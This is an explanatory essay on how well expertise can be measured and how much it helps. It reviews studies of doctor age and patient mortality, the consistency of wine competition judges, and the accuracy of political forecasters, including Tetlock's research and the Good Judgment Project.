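Comparing doctors by how many of their patients die can be misleading, because patients don't choose doctors at random. Suppose a senior and a junior doctor are equally good, and that severely ill patients have a 20% risk of dying while everyone else has a 4% risk. If the senior doctor treats 70 severely ill patients and 30 others, about 15 will die. If the junior doctor treats 30 severely ill patients and 70 others, about 9 will die. If both doctors treated 50 severely ill patients and 50 others, each would lose about 12. Researchers can adjust for the illnesses in patients' records, but not for what the records leave out.

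In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) avoided much of this problem by studying hospitalists, physicians who specialise in hospital care. Hospitalists work scheduled shifts, often a week on and a week off, and patients are treated by whoever is working when they arrive. Within one hospital, the doctor's age should therefore have almost nothing to do with how ill the patient is. Consistent with this, older and younger doctors had patients with similar characteristics.

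The data covered 736,537 hospital stays between 2011 and 2014 by patients aged 65 or over on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Of the patients whose doctor was under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those whose doctor was 60 or over. If the doctors caused the difference, there was one extra death for every 77 patients the oldest group treated. The odds of death rose by about 3% per decade of the doctor's age before 60 and by about 22% per decade after it. Readmission rates did not vary with the doctor's age.

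Among hospitalists with more than about 200 admissions a year, patients' odds of death rose by 1% for each decade of the doctor's age, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (confidence interval −1% to 3%). Among those with fewer than 90 admissions, the odds rose by 19% per decade.

Because hospitalists work in shifts, chance decides which patients they treat, but older and younger hospitalists may still differ in ways other than age. The specialty only emerged in the 1990s, so many of the oldest hospitalists probably began in primary care and switched later. The study is therefore good evidence that older hospitalists had worse results, but much weaker evidence about why.

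Years of practice may relate to quality of care differently than age does. *Practice Trends and Characteristics of US Hospitalists From 2012 to 2018* (Ryskina, Shultz and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which the patients of more experienced hospitalists died less often. However, Tsugawa and colleagues found the same pattern with years since the end of training as with age, though they lacked that information for over a third of the doctors. Both findings could be right if hospitalists improve in their first few years and decline much later.

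### Surgeons

*Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite pattern in surgery. The study covered 45,826 surgeons and 892,187 Medicare patients who had one of 20 major operations. It included only emergency and urgent operations, to limit the chance that patients and surgeons had picked each other. This is a weaker safeguard than a shift schedule, because a hospital can still call in a senior surgeon for a hard case.

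| Doctor's age | Deaths among hospitalists' patients | Deaths among surgeons' patients |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 60 or over | 12.1% | 6.3% |

The gap among surgeons is a quarter of that among hospitalists and amounts to one death per 333 operations. As with therapists, attrition rather than learning could explain it, since weaker surgeons may stop operating as they age and move into administration or teaching. Younger surgeons also trained under newer limits on working hours, so they may have started their careers with less practice.

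For planned operations, the researchers found no relationship between a surgeon's age and patient mortality. Experienced surgeons may get more complicated patients for these operations, which could hide any advantage of their experience.

Other research on surgeons is inconsistent. Two older studies reviewed by Choudhry and colleagues, on heart bypass surgery and surgery to clear the neck arteries, found higher mortality among surgeons with more years in practice. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, a meta-analysis, found mortality about 14% higher for old surgeons than for middle-aged ones (confidence interval 2% to 28%), but results varied widely across the pooled studies. *Surgical Outcomes and Patient Expectations and Satisfaction in Spine Surgery*, which followed 3,421 patients, found that pain and disability after a year did not depend on the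 surgeon's age.

*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox et al., 2026) reviewed 17 observational studies, 14 of them on surgeons, covering 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients generally died less often, but differences in deaths around the time of the operation were inconsistent and often insignificant. The reviewers rated seven of the studies as having a severe or critical risk of bias, and the cutoff for "older" ranged from 45 to 65. The three studies of non-surgical care found some evidence that younger physicians' patients died less often. The best guess is that a surgeon's age matters little for whether a patient survives the operation, and that older doctors outside surgery do slightly worse.

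### Results that arrive soon, late or never

Differences in feedback on patient outcomes could explain this contrast. A surgeon sees bleeding at once and an infection within days. A family doctor who doesn't prescribe aspirin to a patient with angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) will probably never learn whether it would have prevented a heart attack three years later. In a study of 3,293 doctors in Quebec, those with more than 20 years in practice had 42% lower odds of prescribing aspirin to such patients than those with under 10 years. Doctors also get little feedback on missed screening tests, because most people who skip one come to no harm and the few cancers are found years later, often by another doctor.

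*Surgeon age in relation to patients' long-term survival after gastrectomy* covered about 1,650 people who had surgery for stomach cancer. Over five years, patients of surgeons aged 55 or over had a 21% higher death rate than patients of surgeons aged 46 or under (confidence interval 4% to 41%). Deaths within 90 days did not differ significantly. Surgeons are likely to hear about these early deaths, so this pattern is what one would expect if they learn mainly from results they see. But few patients die within 90 days, so the study could easily have missed a difference in early deaths.

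This explanation doesn't easily fit hospitalists, who can also learn within a month whether a patient died. But they can learn little from deaths alone. A hospitalist with 100 patients can expect about 11 deaths, and chance typically moves that number by three in either direction, so no individual could notice a difference of 1.3 deaths. Surgeons couldn't learn from death rates either, but they get frequent smaller signals, such as whether a stitch holds.

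Tsugawa and colleagues suggest that surgery also depends more on procedural skill, and hospital medicine more on knowledge. Knowledge of drugs may go out of date faster than surgical skill, regardless of feedback. These studies can't separate the effect of feedback from that of the type of skill, because the fields with the quickest feedback also depend most on manual skill.

### Practice counted in cases

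Years in practice are a crude measure of how much a doctor has practised, because one surgeon might remove 200 gallbladders a year and another five. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, a meta-analysis, describes a study in which surgeons who had done more than 80 of these operations had 44% lower odds of injuring the bile duct than surgeons who had done fewer than 20. The meta-analysis's pooled estimate from three other studies, with surgeons split at 100 operations, was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm from greater experience.

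The findings are more consistent for cancer surgery. *Practice Patterns and Outcomes Among Surgical Oncology Fellowship Graduates* compared surgeons who often performed a given complex operation with those who rarely did. The frequent operators had about 20% lower odds of serious complications, with similar reductions in early, middle and late career (20%, 19% and 22%). How often a surgeon performed the operation made no difference to deaths within 90 days, which depended more on the patient's age and other illnesses and on how many nurses the hospital had. So recent practice at a specific operation seems to reduce complications at any career stage.

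However, high volume may be a result of skill as well as a source of it, because good surgeons attract referrals. The same doubt applies to the busy hospitalists. Doctors whose skills are declining may choose, or be pressed, to see fewer patients, which would leave the best older doctors in the high-volume group.

### Ageing, outdated training or too little practice

Hospitals would respond differently depending on why older doctors do worse. Refresher courses might fix outdated training, and a fuller schedule might fix a lack of practice, but neither would do much about ageing.

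According to *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?*, ageing makes it harder to recall knowledge and to learn new things. If ageing is the main reason older doctors provide worse care, the same doctor should get worse over time even at tasks that haven't changed since medical school. The steep rise in patient deaths for hospitalists over 60 could be due to ageing, but it could also be because their generation trained before the specialty existed.

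Outdated training should matter most where recommended treatments have changed. In one survey of 1,211 doctors, those under 40 were more likely to believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. Older doctors may also respond less to new evidence. In *Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses*, a randomised survey about simulated emergencies, reading a new case report changed junior doctors' decisions in every clinical area tested. Among physicians with more than 15 years of experience, none of the 25 comparisons showed a significant change. But the comparison by experience was exploratory, and experienced doctors may be right not to let a single case change their decisions.

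Data from a single year can't separate the effects of ageing from those of outdated training. In 2012, every doctor who graduated in 1980 had been out of medical school for 32 years, so graduation year and years since graduation gave the same information. Choudhry and colleagues thought the ideal study would follow a group of doctors over time, but they considered it impractical and warned that changes in health care could distort the results. For example, if drugs improve, an ageing doctor's patients may do better each decade even as her judgement gets worse.

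Researchers could partly solve this problem by comparing doctors of different ages within each year and repeating the comparison for decades. If 60-year-old hospitalists in 2032 have worked in hospitals since they trained but still have worse results than their 35-year-old colleagues, it becomes less likely that the earlier gap came from one generation's unusual careers. Researchers could then check whether the gap was confined to treatments that had changed since the older doctors trained, which would suggest outdated knowledge.

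Testing whether lack of practice affects older doctors' care requires changes in workload that the doctors didn't choose. When a hospital closes, for instance, nearby hospitals suddenly have more patients. If older doctors at those hospitals improved as their caseloads grew, compared with older doctors elsewhere, practice would be the likely reason.

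## Wine judges: scoring the same wine twice

Researchers can test a wine judge's consistency by pouring three glasses from one bottle and hiding them among other wines. They can't do the same with doctors, who would notice the same patient coming in three times. No instrument can measure whether a wine deserves a gold medal, so most research on wine judges looks at how consistent each judge is and how much judges agree with each other.

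### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who had taught statistics, owned a small winery in California and noticed that his wines won medals at some competitions and nothing at others. After he joined the advisory board of the California State Fair's wine competition, he was able to test its judges. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports the results. From 2005 to 2008, he tested 65 to 70 judges a year. They sat in panels of four, and each panel tasted a series of 30 samples, three of them from the same bottle.

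About 10% of the judges scored identical samples of a wine within a single medal group, such as silver. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

Counting medal changes is a harsh way to measure a judge's consistency. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, which many competitions follow, bronze starts at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90. A judge who gives the same wine 88, 89 and 90 is very consistent but has still moved it from silver to gold. With medal bands five points wide, a judge whose three scores span only two points will cross a boundary 40% of the time.

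According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), judges' ratings of the same wine varied by about four points in either direction, and only about one judge in ten regularly stayed within two. For a wine rated 88, four points either way gives a range of 84 to 92, which covers all three medals.

Tasting 30 wines in a row is tiring, and the order matters. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, lists palate fatigue, meal breaks and the lingering taste of the previous wine among the things that can change a score. Some judges admit being tempted to reward a dry, acidic wine after several sweeter ones because it is refreshing. One experiment found that knowledgeable tasters were more prone than less knowledgeable ones to biases from a wine's position in the sequence. A judge with an excellent palate could therefore fail Hodgson's test because of these effects.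 But judges work under the same conditions when they award real medals, so fatigue can make the medals unreliable too.

The argument that taste has no right answer can justify two judges scoring a wine differently, since one may love oak and the other hate it, but it can't justify one judge giving the same bottle different scores in a single flight.

Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times (*Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*) that contest judges don't have enough training in sensory perception to give repeatable evaluations. If she is right, better training might make judges more consistent, and Hodgson's method would be a good way to test this.

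### Gold medals across competitions

In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) tracked more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 entered in more than three competitions, 47% won gold in at least one, but 84% of those gold medallists won nothing in another.

The 84% sounds worse than it is, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail. For example, a good wine that wins some kind of medal 80% of the time could win gold at one competition, enter four others, and still have a 59% chance of winning nothing in at least one of them.

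Hodgson's stronger finding was that winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another. If each competition gave gold to a random 12% of its entries, about 47% of the wines that entered five competitions would win at least one. If golds depended mainly on quality, the same wines would keep winning, so the medals would go to fewer wines.

Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, called the idea that everything is chance "hogwash". He had a reason to defend his contest, which charged $75 for each of about 3,600 wines, or roughly $270,000 in total. Joe Roberts, a wine blogger who doesn't judge contests, had a better objection. He argued that a gold from a well-designed contest could mean something but would look random when mixed with results from bad ones. If only two of the 13 contests judged well, they would form just one of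 the 78 possible pairs, so their agreement would be hard to see. Roberts admitted that consumers can't tell which contests are good.

Competitions also have different rules for awarding medals. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, compared five leading international competitions and found that the share of entries that win a medal ranges from 30% to 83%. A score of 90 earns gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain. Different thresholds alone can't explain Hodgson's result, however. If the judges agreed about quality, wines that won gold at a strict competition would also win gold at a lenient one.

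A more likely partial explanation is that wineries enter wines they think are good, so judges have to rank wines of similar quality. Bodington (2025), in *Wine Stars & Bars*, points out that even unskilled judges would agree to put a glass of vinegar last. That fits Hodgson's finding that judges are more consistent about what they dislike. Judges who can't rank good wines may therefore still be useful for weeding out bad ones.

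### Can a panel average out the errors?

Later research on the judges is more favorable. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, examined 54 judges who scored 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' scores correlated strongly and positively with those of other judges, while about 10% gave scores indistinguishable from random ones. At the 2019 California State Fair, the correlations between pairs of judges were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

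Wine judges agree with one another about as much as Einhorn's pathologists and the judges who rated pigs did. Unlike the pig judges, many wine judges can't repeat their own ratings, so some of the disagreement among them must be noise.

Averaging several judges' scores should remove much of that noise. If two typical judges' scores correlate at 0.5, the averages of two separate panels of four should correlate at 0.8 (4 × 0.5 divided by 1 + 3 × 0.5). Even if the judges' scores correlate at only 0.3, the panel averages should correlate at 0.63. Two competitions with panels like these should give gold to many of the same wines, but Hodgson found no sign of this.

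Perhaps judging had improved. His data on medals came from 2003, and State Fair officials were considering changes after his first study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wine judges are rather unsteady, study finds* (2009). But members of a panel may also agree for reasons that have little to do with quality. If all four taste a crisp wine right after several sweet ones, all four may score it too high, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. State Fair judges also get a form that lists each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and sugar, and expectations can change scores. In a 2014 study by Robert Ashton, judges gave New Jersey wines higher ratings after being told the wines came from California.

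Judges may also influence one another directly. In the 1976 "Judgment of Paris", a blind tasting in which Californian wines beat French ones, the judges reportedly discussed the wines while scoring them. Bodington reanalysed the scores for the white wines and found a correlation of 1.00 between two of the judges. Overall agreement was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale from 0 (no consensus) to 1 (identical rankings). This is equivalent to an average correlation of a little under 0.4 between two judges' rankings.

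Hodgson found that only about half of the State Fair panels based their awards solely on the quality of the wine. So panels probably do better than single judges, but four judges are too few, or too similar in their errors, to make a medal dependable.

How much averaging helps depends on the judges' flaws. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, separate bias, discrimination and variation. A judge who gives every wine three points too few is biased, but this doesn't change the ranking if the whole panel tastes the same wines, because every total falls equally. Random variation in the average score shrinks as the panel grows. A judge who can't tell good wines from mediocre ones only dilutes the others' scores and is better replaced.

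### Trained tasters and ordinary drinkers

Hodgson didn't test ordinary drinkers, so his experiment can't show whether judges are more consistent than the people who buy the wine. Other studies compare trained and untrained people's preferences and their ability to tell wines apart.

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 6,175 ratings from 506 people at 17 tastings where neither the tasters nor the servers knew the wines' prices. When one wine cost ten times as much as another, people without training rated it about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. The roughly 12% with some training, such as a sommelier course, rated it about 7 points higher, though the evidence that they preferred more expensive wine was weak (p ≈ 0.095). Price and training together explained only 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

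Preferring expensive wine is a sign of skill only if expensive wine is better. Trained tasters may have learned to notice real quality or to like what the wine trade values. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest that people with a particular kind of palate may be more likely to take wine courses.

Telling wines apart is a cleaner test because it has a right answer. Roman Weil poured two wines into three glasses and asked people to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. When one wine came from a vintage that a famous critic had praised and the other from one he had panned, 41% of people chose correctly. When the two were a producer's reserve wine and its regular one, 40% did. In both cases one wine cost roughly ten times as much as the other.

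If some tasters could always tell the difference and the rest guessed, a 41% success rate would mean that only about 12% could tell. Weil also found that people who picked the right glass were about as likely to prefer the "bad" vintage as the "good" one. But on the same assumption, about 70% of them had guessed, so their preferences are weak evidence of which vintage discerning drinkers prefer.

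Decades of tasting may not help much either. The Princeton Wine Group, which includes several economists, has met about eight times a year since the 1980s and tasted more than 1,700 wines. Axios' *Love is blind, especially when it comes to wine* (2025) reports that, with one exception, the group's statistical analyses found no reliable differences between the wines. But a small group can easily miss a real difference in one evening, particularly between wines that are all fairly good.

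Some people do learn to identify wines. Wang and Prešern (2018), in *Does Blind Tasting Work?*, analysed the Oxford University Blind Tasting Society's training season. Members became more accurate at naming the grape variety, and the group's most common guess about a wine's grape, location or vintage was right more often than expected from how frequently each type of wine appeared. Capehart (2019), in *Does Blind Tasting Work?*, reanalysed the data and found that training had only small effects on accuracy. He also warned that training may only select better tasters, which could happen if weaker ones stopped coming.

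### Predicting Bordeaux from the weather

In the 1980s and 1990s, the economist Orley Ashenfelter developed a formula for the quality of Bordeaux vintages that didn't require tasting the wine. According to Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality*, he combined auction prices for a fixed set of Bordeaux wines into one price index for each vintage, then found the weights on temperature, rainfall and the wine's age that best reproduced the index. With those weights, anyone who knows a new vintage's weather can predict its price relative to other vintages.

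The formula rests on how weather affects grapes. In a region as far north as Bordeaux, a warmer growing season generally produces better fruit, while rain in August encourages rot. Ashenfelter found that rain in the winter before the growing season helps, though other researchers have found no effect or a negative one. The weather is public knowledge by harvest, but critics first taste the wine from the barrel when it is six to eight months old.

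Kopsacheilis and colleagues report that the formula has been surprisingly effective at predicting the prices of mature wines. Critics should have an advantage over the formula at this task, because their praise can raise a wine's price and so help make their forecasts come true. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that the ratings of Robert Parker, the most influential critic of his time, raised Bordeaux prices.

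Still, the formula predicts only how good a year was for the region, and a buyer also wants a critic to judge which of two neighbouring châteaux made the better wine that year. Price is also a questionable measure of quality. A meta-analysis that Kopsacheilis and colleagues cite found an average correlation of only 0.30 between wines' prices and people's ratings of them. Corsi and Ashenfelter (2019), in *Predicting Italian Wine Quality from Weather Data and Expert Ratings*, instead measured the quality of Barolo and Barbaresco by several experts' published opinions.

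Amateurs can also compete with critics if there are enough of them. Kopsacheilis and colleagues compared critics' scores for 371 red Bordeaux wines with 39,035 ratings from users of the wine app Vivino. The amateurs' average ratings correlated substantially with the critics' scores, though the critics agreed more with one another. This may be partly because amateurs rate how much they enjoy a wine now, while critics try to judge how good it will be when it matures. Vivino users usually know what they are drinking, so some of their agreement with critics may come from a wine's reputation rather than its taste.

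Both amateurs and critics also gave lower ratings to wines from years with prolonged high temperatures. A formula that assumes warmer is always better could therefore become less accurate as Bordeaux heats up, unless someone re-estimates its weights with recent vintages.

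## Political forecasters against chance, students and simple rules

A forecast that a government will fall by December turns out right or wrong, unlike a wine judge's score. But many political forecasts are too vague to score, so experts rarely learn how accurate they are. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. An expert whose forecast fails can also say that the event nearly happened or still will.

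From 1984 to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and discrimination.

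By most accounts, Tetlock collected 28,000 or 29,000 forecasts, but Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) give 82,361 in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. The larger number probably includes the three probabilities in each answer as separate forecasts, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

### Who beat whom

The table lists the competitors from most to least accurate.

| Competitor | How it forecast | Result |
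|---|---|---|
| Statistical models | from recent values of the quantity and of related ones | far ahead of the experts |
| Extrapolation rules | the recent past will continue | ahead of the average expert |
| Specialists | judgement, in their own field | barely ahead of equal odds |
| Educated outsiders | judgement, outside their own field | about level with specialists |
| Equal odds | 33% for every outcome | – |
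| Berkeley undergraduates | judgement | far behind equal odds |

The ranking of political forecasters against chance, students and simple rules is less certain in the middle than at the ends. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that the average human forecaster beat or tied some of the simpler algorithms, while Tschoegl and Armstrong say forecasters often did worse than if they had given every outcome equal odds.

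Popular accounts disagree about whether the book defends experts or condemns them. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* calls it a devastating critique and attacks Mooney for citing it as a defence. The two sides may have different comparisons in mind. Experts clearly beat the undergraduates, as Collins, LeCompte and the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2007) all report. Caplan adds that this is the book's only major comparison of experts with laypeople. But specialists did not beat the educated outsiders, who were sophisticated professionals answering questions outside their specialty, such as a specialist on the Soviet Union answering a question about Canada.

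Comparing experts with outsiders is a good test of what subject knowledge adds, because the two groups have similar education and probably similar intelligence. The comparison suggests that detailed knowledge of a country does little to improve on the forecasts of a well-informed professional. Tschoegl and Armstrong see this as support for Armstrong's older claim that expertise stops improving forecasts beyond a low threshold, which the undergraduates apparently had not reached.

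Students could do much worse than equal odds, which requires no knowledge, because equal odds is a cautious strategy. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so forecasts of 33% are perfectly calibrated, though they have no discrimination. A forecaster who knows a little but is too confident can easily do worse. Suppose Ken and Lena always favour the same outcome and are right half the time. The Brier scores add up the squared errors for all three outcomes.

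| Forecaster | Probabilities | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Lena | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.06 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| Equal odds | 33%, 33%, 33% | – | – | 0.67 |

Lena picks the right outcome much more often than the one time in three expected from chance, but she would need to be right about 57% of the time to beat equal odds. Equal odds are harder to beat than random guessing, although Tetlock compared them to a chimp and popular accounts often treat the two as the same. A chimp that threw a dart and put 100% on whatever it hit would average 1.33, a much worse score than equal odds get. Barely beating equal odds is therefore better than it sounds, but still poor for a professional.

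Extrapolation rules did well partly because things usually stay much as they are. LeCompte reports that people overestimated the probability of change, and that specialists did so more than outsiders. A specialist can probably think of more ways for a regime to collapse. Each may be possible, but together they can make collapse seem more likely than it is.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Years of experience, doctorates and access to classified information did not separate good forecasters from bad ones. These results are weaker than they sound, because almost everyone in the study was highly educated and worked in a related profession, so a doctorate can't explain much of the variation in their accuracy even if education matters a great deal in the wider population.

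Forecasters' thinking style mattered more than their political views, though moderates did better than extremists. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of Tetlock's book, divides forecasters into foxes and hedgehogs, labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes know many little things, draw on several traditions and accept ambiguity. Hedgehogs know one big thing, work within a single tradition and apply its formulas to messy problems. Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. According to LeCompte, their advantage held for short-term and long-term forecasts, and among both specialists and outsiders.

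Hedgehogs did especially badly at long-term forecasts in their own fields. More knowledge may have hurt them by giving them more ways to defend their theory.

The two groups also learned differently from their results. Tetlock compared how much people changed their minds with how much they should have according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. When events went against their forecasts, foxes made 59% of the prescribed change and hedgehogs made 19%. When events went their way, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs made 80%.

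Suppose a fox and a hedgehog are each 75% sure of a theory that gives an event an 80% chance, while the rival theory gives it 20%. The event happens, but in a similar test a year later it doesn't. The two results cancel out, so both people should again be 75% sure. If they updated their beliefs at the rates Tetlock found, the fox would end up 70% sure and the hedgehog 85%. Over a long career of mixed results, a hedgehog could therefore become almost certain of a theory that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

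Clear feedback doesn't guarantee learning, because people can explain it away. Unlike the clinicians who never heard from their patients again, Tetlock's experts knew whether the Soviet Union had collapsed. When they were wrong, they said that their forecast had nearly come true, that it was only early, or that it had been the right mistake to make. They rarely extended the "nearly true" defence to rivals. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they really had.

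The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was still about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Collins reports that the average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average fox forecast beat about 70% of foxes. Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, suggests that clients consult four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic one.

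Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios involving events such as elections and economic downturns. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. When the experts had to adjust their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Open-minded people may start to find a scenario too plausible when they imagine it in detail.

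### Were the questions too hard?

Caplan admired the book but thought it underestimated experts. On Econlib (2005), he pointed out that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would consider "dumb". Caplan took these to be the questions on which a field has reached a consensus, where experts would have done best. He later added that Tetlock had also made the questions too easy to answer by chance, by dividing the possible answers into three reasonable ranges. Without those ranges, a random guess at economic growth could be a million per cent.

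The choice of questions can greatly affect how far experts appear to beat chance. Suppose experts average 0.62 on hard questions and 0.10 on questions where their field agrees, while giving every outcome equal odds scores 0.67 (lower is better). On a test with equal numbers of hard and easy questions, the experts would average 0.36 and look far better than chance.

But easy questions would help most of the other competitors too. An extrapolation rule would correctly predict that France won't invade Spain next year, and so would a psychology student. Caplan's objection is strong against the comparison with equal odds but weaker against the comparison with extrapolation rules, which Collins considers the fairer standard. The objection could also matter for comparisons with laypeople, on questions where experts agree and the public disagrees. Caplan's own research is about such disagreements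 between economists and the public. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Caplan's post that he hoped someone would test the idea.

In a 2010 symposium on Tetlock's 2005 book in the journal *Critical Review*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that experts have accumulated unusually many facts about a subject, but that turning those facts into predictions is a separate skill their training doesn't cover. This seems right, and it would explain why specialists and outsiders did equally well. But Tetlock's main point still holds, since governments and television programmes ask experts for predictions as well as facts.

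When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book or the symposium had already considered each of his points. In the book, Tetlock had rescored the forecasts to give hedgehogs extra credit for bold predictions that came true, difficult questions and near misses. Foxes still scored higher unless the adjustments were implausibly large. Some hedgehogs said their theories would prove right in the long run, but the theories contradicted one another, so only a few could be right.

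By 2014, Tetlock and his colleagues were instead stressing that the study gave participants little incentive to do their best, because it promised them anonymity and had no public winners or losers. Many answers were probably quick guesses. This is a reason to expect motivated forecasters to score better, but it doesn't easily explain why specialists had no advantage, since they could presumably guess just as quickly about their own fields.

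### The Good Judgment Project

The tournaments that produced the superforecasters began in 2011 and gave people much better incentives. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as leadership changes and military clashes. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that their group, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin each year.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, in which forecasters answered 199 questions. Participants needed at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, but they didn't need to know anything about politics. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training taught them to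 ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

At the end of the first year, the researchers put the 60 superforecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams, a step they called "tracking" after the school practice of grouping pupils by ability. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month. A forecaster who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.50.

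| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. In the middle two weeks, their errors were about a third smaller than those of the trained teams and half those of untrained individuals. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so these averages may partly reflect how hard those questions were, but superforecasters still did much better when the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

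Training had a smaller effect, but it lasted for the whole tournament year, which is remarkable for so short a course. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by about 10%, and that working in teams or prediction markets added about as much. The biggest gain, about 35%, came from better ways of combining forecasts. One was to push the crowd's average towards 0% or 100%. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence and each say 70%, the combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure.

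Superforecasters also worked harder. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in the regular teams, and answered 95 questions rather than 61. Some of their advantage may be persistence, which other people could presumably copy. Updating their predictions more often can't explain all of it, though, because they were already well ahead in the first week.

### How stable were the best?

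If the top forecasters had mostly been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second year. One group of experts the project consulted predicted this decline. If forecasters' results followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, the top 2% would average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the first year and 1.2 in the second.

Mellers and colleagues found no such decline. This is strong evidence of skill, but with only 85 questions in the first year, some people must have got into the top 2% partly by luck. The elite teams probably made their members better, which would have offset the expected decline. Being called superforecasters may have helped too, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the group would have done without the label. To find out, researchers would have to leave half of the top performers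 in ordinary teams without telling them how well they had done.

A forecaster's score on a single question is very weak evidence of skill. In September 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which matched how often such clashes had happened in the past, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues think some of this uncertainty is inherent, so no forecaster could have achieved near-perfect scores.

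### Finding skilled forecasters

Political forecasters clearly differ in skill. They range from students who do worse than if they had given every outcome equal odds to superforecasters whose errors are half those of ordinary volunteers, though nobody has measured both groups on the same scale. Credentials may help distinguish the worst forecasters from the average ones, since Tetlock's professionals beat the undergraduates, but they don't seem to identify the best.

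Research on what does identify the top supports this. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, sort the signs of forecasting skill into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. accuracy on earlier questions
2. closeness to the crowd's forecasts
3. behaviour, such as how often someone updates
4. results on psychological tests, including intelligence and foxlike thinking
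5. expertise, including knowledge tests, qualifications and self-ratings

A person's forecasting record is therefore a better guide to their accuracy than their degrees. Few pundits have such a record, and fame is a poor substitute for one. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts tended to be more overconfident the more prominent they were in the media. Hedgehogs, who tell simple, dramatic stories, also make better television than foxes, who list exceptions.

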